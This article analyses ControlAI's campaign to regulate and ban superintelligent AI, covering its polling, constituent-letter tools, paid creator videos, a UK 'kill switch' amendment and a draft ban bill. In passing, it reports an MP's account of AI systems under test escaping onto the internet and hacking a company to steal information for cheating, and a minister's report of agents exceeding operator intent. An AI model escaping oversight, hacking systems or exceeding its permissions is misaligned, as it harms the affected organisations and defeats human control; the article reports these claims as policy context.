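To show lawmakers that voters care, García Martínez brings press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll ControlAI commissioned. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 and weighted the answers to represent all UK adults. She reports that 79% supported creating a UK AI regulator and 87% supported requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

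ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives short descriptions of the policies, not the questions that YouGov asked. It describes the 87% result as support for "a safety regime for AI development", while TIME describes it as support for a law requiring proof of safety before release. The page doesn't include the 79% figure, and its closest result is 74% support for turning the government's AI Safety Institute into a regulator. The wording matters because almost anyone will agree that a product should be proven safe if the question doesn't mention what the proof would cost or whether a developer could provide it.

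CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports a nationally representative survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. So ControlAI's sponsorship probably doesn't explain the large majority for a regulator in its own poll.

In the January 2025 poll, 60% favoured prohibiting AI smarter than humans, 27 points fewer than favoured proof of safety. Random error for a sample of this size is only about two points. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 60% also believed in October 2023 that public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, though the two descriptions of the policy differ slightly.

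People can support a policy without caring much about it. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and effects on relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An MP could fairly conclude that a ban would be popular but would win few votes.

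### What members of the public send

Only lawmakers sign ControlAI's campaign statement. ControlAI asks members of the public to write to their own representatives. A British user enters a postcode on *Write to your MP* and gets an email to send. An early version of *Take Action* said that this took less than a minute and that the email would be about signing the campaign statement. Americans could generate a message for ControlAI to send to their senators. *How You Can Help* now offers emails, letters and phone calls, and directs people with five minutes a week to MicroCommit, which gives them small regular tasks. Supporters in Britain can also join local groups called Citizens Chapters.

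For people in other countries, ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provides a letter to copy. The writer cites the 2023 warning, expresses concern that companies are trying to build superintelligence anyway, and urges the representative to call publicly for new laws and help form "a coalition aimed at banning superintelligence". The letter quotes the warning accurately but adds that the risk of extinction comes from superintelligence, which is ControlAI's interpretation, since the warning is about AI in general.

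The letter therefore asks for more than the British statement does. On the page about its British work, ControlAI now also invites people to use its tool to call for a law banning superintelligence. An MP who responds to such an email by signing the statement has done less than the constituent asked.

By January 2026, according to Andrea Miotti, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used the tools to send over 160,000 messages, or about five each. The average is this high partly because every American has two senators, so one visit can produce two messages, and partly because ControlAI emails its supporters with further requests. The number of people is therefore a better measure of public support than the number of messages. By comparison, around 200,000 people in Britain alone wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, a climate campaign, according to lgonza's assessment.

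Most of ControlAI's messages evidently went to American lawmakers. Its newsletter has more than 200,000 readers, and lgonza estimates that about a quarter of the mailing list is in Britain. These British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026. lgonza estimates that the emails led to five to ten signatures, which is roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails and at most 8% of the British signatories. lgonza does not explain the basis for this estimate, and it excludes emails that only made an MP more willing to accept a briefing, an effect García Martínez considers important.

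The low yield is unsurprising, since 10,000 emails spread evenly over 650 MPs would be about 15 each for the whole campaign. The MP for Northampton South, writing in PoliticsHome, reports receiving more than 500 emails a week, some from charities' template campaigns. A few letters in constituents' own words might stand out more than a larger number of identical ones, though ControlAI has published no comparison.

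The public can sign a different text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition and was promoted by ControlAI. By one count on its website, it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. These signatures are separate from ControlAI's counts of 30,000 people and 160,000 messages, and the totals cannot be added together because many people may have both signed the petition and written to a lawmaker.

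### Paid videos

ControlAI's own YouTube channel draws few viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all its videos together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million views. Miotti told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from creators.

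ControlAI counts 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Many of those subscribers won't have watched the videos, and some subscribe to several of the channels, so they are counted more than once. The two videos with published view counts had 3.4 million views between them, which is a large audience for a group of ControlAI's size.

ControlAI paid for at least some of these videos. The newspaper calls the SciShow episode sponsored and Green's work for ControlAI a "paid post". ControlAI's own descriptions are vaguer. Miotti's summary of the year calls the videos collaborations, and on its home page ControlAI says it briefs creators and helps them produce "top-tier educational content", without mentioning payment. The newspaper does not report the price or how the videos were labelled, so it is unclear from its account whether viewers knew who had paid.

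Green does not share his sponsor's view. He told the newspaper that he takes a range of opinions seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with both critics of AI hype and people who fear extinction. His doubts make it harder to dismiss him as a mouthpiece, but they also show how much control ControlAI gives up when it moves from briefings to videos. García Martínez chooses her words to sound careful, while one of the creator videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

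Critics of the wider movement object to its funding. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. Wealthy donors have spent heavily on AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on its own programme for creators. But most people in Britain already supported regulation in 2023, so ControlAI's videos cannot have created that majority. The Seismic Foundation also found that people worry least about extinction, whereas we would expect them to worry about it most if campaigners had manufactured their distrust.

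Other critics suspect that these warnings help the AI companies. A blogger at fromjason.xyz accuses Green of repeating arguments that company heads use to obtain rules that would shut out open-source competitors. This criticism applies to some extent to ControlAI's licensing proposal, since large companies can afford licensing more easily than small ones. It applies much less to a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the leading companies from building what they say they are trying to build. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had a different complaint. She told the newspaper that money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

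## The UK bill and other proposals for a ban

In spring 2026 ControlAI began helping MPs to write law as well as asking them for signatures. It started with NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as energy and water. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's statement, proposed the amendment. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the group worked with him on it. Eleven other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

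### The "kill switch" amendment

Sobel's amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, would let the government take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network. The compromise would also have to be reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order and hold regular exercises.

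The emergency powers cover only AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Read literally, they would not apply to a system that escaped while its developer was still testing it. Yet in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel illustrates the danger with such an escape, in which OpenAI systems under test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, to steal information that would help them cheat.

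The amendment mentions superintelligence only in its last paragraph, which lists topics for a six-monthly government report. One topic is AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as ...". ControlAI's Canadian statement uses the same wording for these three capabilities. The word "including" makes superintelligence one example of a wider group, and no power or offence depends on the term. ControlAI therefore overstates what the text does when it says the amendment defines superintelligence and could be the first law anywhere to do so.

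MPs debated NC12 along with many other proposed clauses on 16 June, as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. They evidently did not adopt it, because Sobel later urged the House of Lords to take it up in the autumn. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, has proposed similar powers in the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. At the end of November the bill had still not passed, and the government's summary of it did not include a power to shut down AI.

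### ControlAI's draft and the bill before Parliament

Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome that a kill switch has limits, and said the deeper problem was what to do about AI more capable than the people guarding against it. On 8 September 2026, he introduced a bill to ban such systems. The day before, the AI minister had told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. The minister also said that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

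In his speech, Sobel called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports the speech and describes ControlAI's draft as the bill that Sobel introduced. But ControlAI's draft is titled the "Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill", while Stan gives the title of the bill before Parliament as the "Artificial Superintelligence Bill". An MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with little more than a title and publish the text later. The two bills share an aim and probably most of their content, but the details below come from ControlAI's draft and may not match the text that MPs would vote on.

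ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police. The definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. It also sets a lower bar than ControlAI's home page, which describes AI more powerful than any nation, because a system might circumvent the police without being stronger than the state.

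It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally or to recklessly risk its development. Intentionally deploying or operating one would be a separate offence. Developers could not argue in their defence that the work was meant to be beneficial or that it followed a voluntary safety code. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would have to order the forfeiture of the models and equipment involved.

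The draft divides precursors into three groups and treats each differently:

- **Resources**, above all computing power. Providers that the government designates would record who their customers are, how much they use and, as far as the provider knows, what for.
- **Skills** that an AI system can exercise without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data.
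- **Accelerants**, which for now means automated AI research. The draft bans this outright, with the same penalties as for superintelligence itself.

The draft's ban on automated research is narrower than the one ControlAI proposed in its 2025 submission to the White House, which would have stopped AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems at all. The draft's ban applies only if an AI system shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each main stage. An engineer could therefore still use a coding assistant. A company might also comply by having an employee approve each stage without understanding it. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in its provisions on skills, but it has no such rule for automated research.

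The Home Secretary would enforce the law. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without letting the company watch. If one of the listed skills was approaching a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The draft leaves out licensing and proof of safety before a system runs, two of the four measures in the Direct Institutional Plan. It is also unfinished in places. For example, the provision that sets the fine for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

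The government would also have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban, though the law couldn't oblige other governments to agree to a treaty. Ministers would have to hold or co-host an international meeting every six months, report to Parliament each year on progress, and prepare plans for the possibility that someone builds superintelligence anyway.

### The letter and the government's refusal

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, the former head of the civil service Robin Butler, and politicians from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP.

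The letter is better evidence of support for a ban than the British campaign statement, which asks only for binding regulation. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. If everyone who signed the letter was among them, about three-quarters of those supporters have now asked for a ban. The share may be lower, since some people who signed the letter may not have signed the statement.

By then the government had already refused to back a ban. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, it said that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, submitted a written question on 11 September about talks with other governments. Lord Wood replied for the government on 28 September that existing regulators oversee most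 AI systems "at the point of use", and that the AI Security Institute shares information about risks with its counterparts abroad (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

Regulating AI where people use it works for a faulty medical tool or a biased hiring system, but it does not address the danger Sobel describes, which could arise while a company is still training or testing a system that nobody else uses. The answer also did not mention Labour's manifesto promise to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models.

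*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had sponsored NC12, was due to argue for restrictions in the Commons on the evening of 26 October. But *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced a debate led by Lake for 19 November and called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is correct, the October debate either did not go ahead or took place outside the main chamber. Both reports appeared before the debates they describe. Lake planned both times to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and for international action.

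Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, for 13 November. Bills of this kind are debated after those of MPs who have won debating time in a ballot. If time runs out before MPs reach one, a single objection can stop it from going further that day. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue, since few become law without government support.

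The government's language changed considerably on 30 November, when Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI able to improve itself without human direction had come much closer in recent months. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange, in which the Prime Minister quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good.

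The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and says Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He is now meeting part of the letter's request by putting AI at the top of the G20 agenda, but he has not proposed a ban. The principle that humans must always keep control would rule out superintelligence if ControlAI is right that nobody can control it. Burnham did not say what should happen to a developer that cannot demonstrate control, the case a ban is meant to deal with.

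### Three other proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement does not specify penalties or an enforcer. ControlAI promoted it, and it has more than 71,000 signatures. Sobel apparently signed it, since he says in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he joined an open letter for an international prohibition "for the foreseeable future".

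In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill would ban superintelligence and any system with certain traits thought to lead to it. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would also pause advanced AI development and set up a federal department for AI. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports a maximum sentence of 20 years, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to progress because it conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. Like the UK bill, the American one targets precursors to superintelligence. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other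 countries on similar bans, but the resemblance between the two bills does not show that it helped to write the American one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow the most advanced work without stopping it. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and letting the government block risky training. After developing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei signed the 2023 extinction warning that ControlAI shows to lawmakers, but he opposes a general pause and runs one of the companies that a ban would stop.

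| | What it would stop | For how long | What would end the restriction | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's British draft | Superintelligence and autonomous AI research in the UK | No end date | Parliament repealing the law | The Home Secretary and the courts |
| Future of Life Institute's statement | Superintelligence | Until its conditions are met | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
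| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence and systems with any precursor trait; it would also pause advanced development | A ban combined with a pause | Casar speaks of "better control" over self-improving AI | A new federal department and the courts |
| Amodei's plan | Training that the government judges too risky | Perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The end of the wait, unless the government intervenes | The government, with outside evaluators |

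These proposals differ most in what happens if the experts still disagree. Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the ban would continue until the experts reached a consensus. ControlAI's draft would keep the ban in force even after a consensus, until Parliament changed the law. Under Amodei's plan, work would resume after the wait unless the government found a reason to block it. A company could therefore reach superintelligence while following Amodei's rules, if neither its own assessments nor the government's checks detected the danger.

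### Whether a ban would catch existing AI

Reason argues that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw systems already in use. The bill defines a precursor trait as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The list includes the ability to automate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The criticism is convincing because the sponsors' own press release said that today's models can do both. By that description, the bill would make it illegal to possess the leading models.

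The libertarian magazine's objection is weaker against ControlAI's draft. The draft does not ban possessing or deploying a system just for having a precursor skill, so a company could keep running a model with some hacking ability. It also counts a skill as a precursor only if the system exercises it without meaningful human direction. An existing model would be illegal only if it met the definition of superintelligence. That definition has no numerical threshold, so prosecutors and courts would have to decide how much damage to national security is "serious" and whether a system could cause it.

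ControlAI's draft would put the next generation of models at much greater legal risk. It treats work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If a skill improves materially without anyone intending it, the court must presume a substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to show that the developer handled that risk unreasonably. When hacking ability doubles every few months, almost any new general-purpose model could trigger that presumption. Reason also objects that the American bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. ControlAI's draft does the same, with a longer maximum sentence.

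The ban on automated research could affect current work. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed this mostly to the company's use of AI in its research. The draft would make such research illegal in Britain if AI systems shaped it without a human approving each main stage in advance.

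ControlAI would probably regard these effects as the purpose of the law. If superintelligence could escape control as soon as it exists, a ban has to stop the work that leads to it, and some of that work is happening now. The draft also requires ministers to explain why their precautions don't go further than necessary, and to keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk. These provisions could prevent some pointless restrictions, but companies would still face the main restriction, since the draft is meant to stop them from building general-purpose models that are substantially better at dangerous tasks.

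### Whether a national ban can work alone

The British draft would not apply to work done entirely abroad. A company could move its research to the United States, and Britain would lose the jobs and expertise without becoming much safer. Sobel himself writes in PoliticsHome that superintelligence would endanger the country that built it "as much as" the rest of the world. If so, a British ban would offer little protection against a system built in California or Beijing.

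Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own. He argues that it would force the government to face the threat, and that Britain is well placed to lead because it hosted the first AI safety summit and founded the first AI Security Institute. He quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet and that "the world should try hard to realise that plan". A country that has already stopped its own companies can more credibly ask others to stop theirs, but it has less to bargain with because it gave up its programme before others agreed to do the same.

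Other governments have so far shown little sign that they would follow. A peer warned in January that President Trump would probably obstruct countries that tried to restrict superintelligence. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response to an earlier essay by Amodei on slowing AI development, and that President Xi Jinping believes AI will "always remain under human control". A government can believe this and still keep building more powerful systems, as Britain's does.

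If no country could control superintelligence, none would gain by building it first, and a treaty would be in every government's interest. But a government that believes it could keep control would see the treaty as giving up a decisive advantage, and might also doubt that its rivals would comply. ControlAI's draft therefore proposes a treaty with inspections and unspecified "measures to induce" other countries to join. The obvious measure is sanctions, which Britain would struggle to impose on the United States, where most of the leading companies are based.
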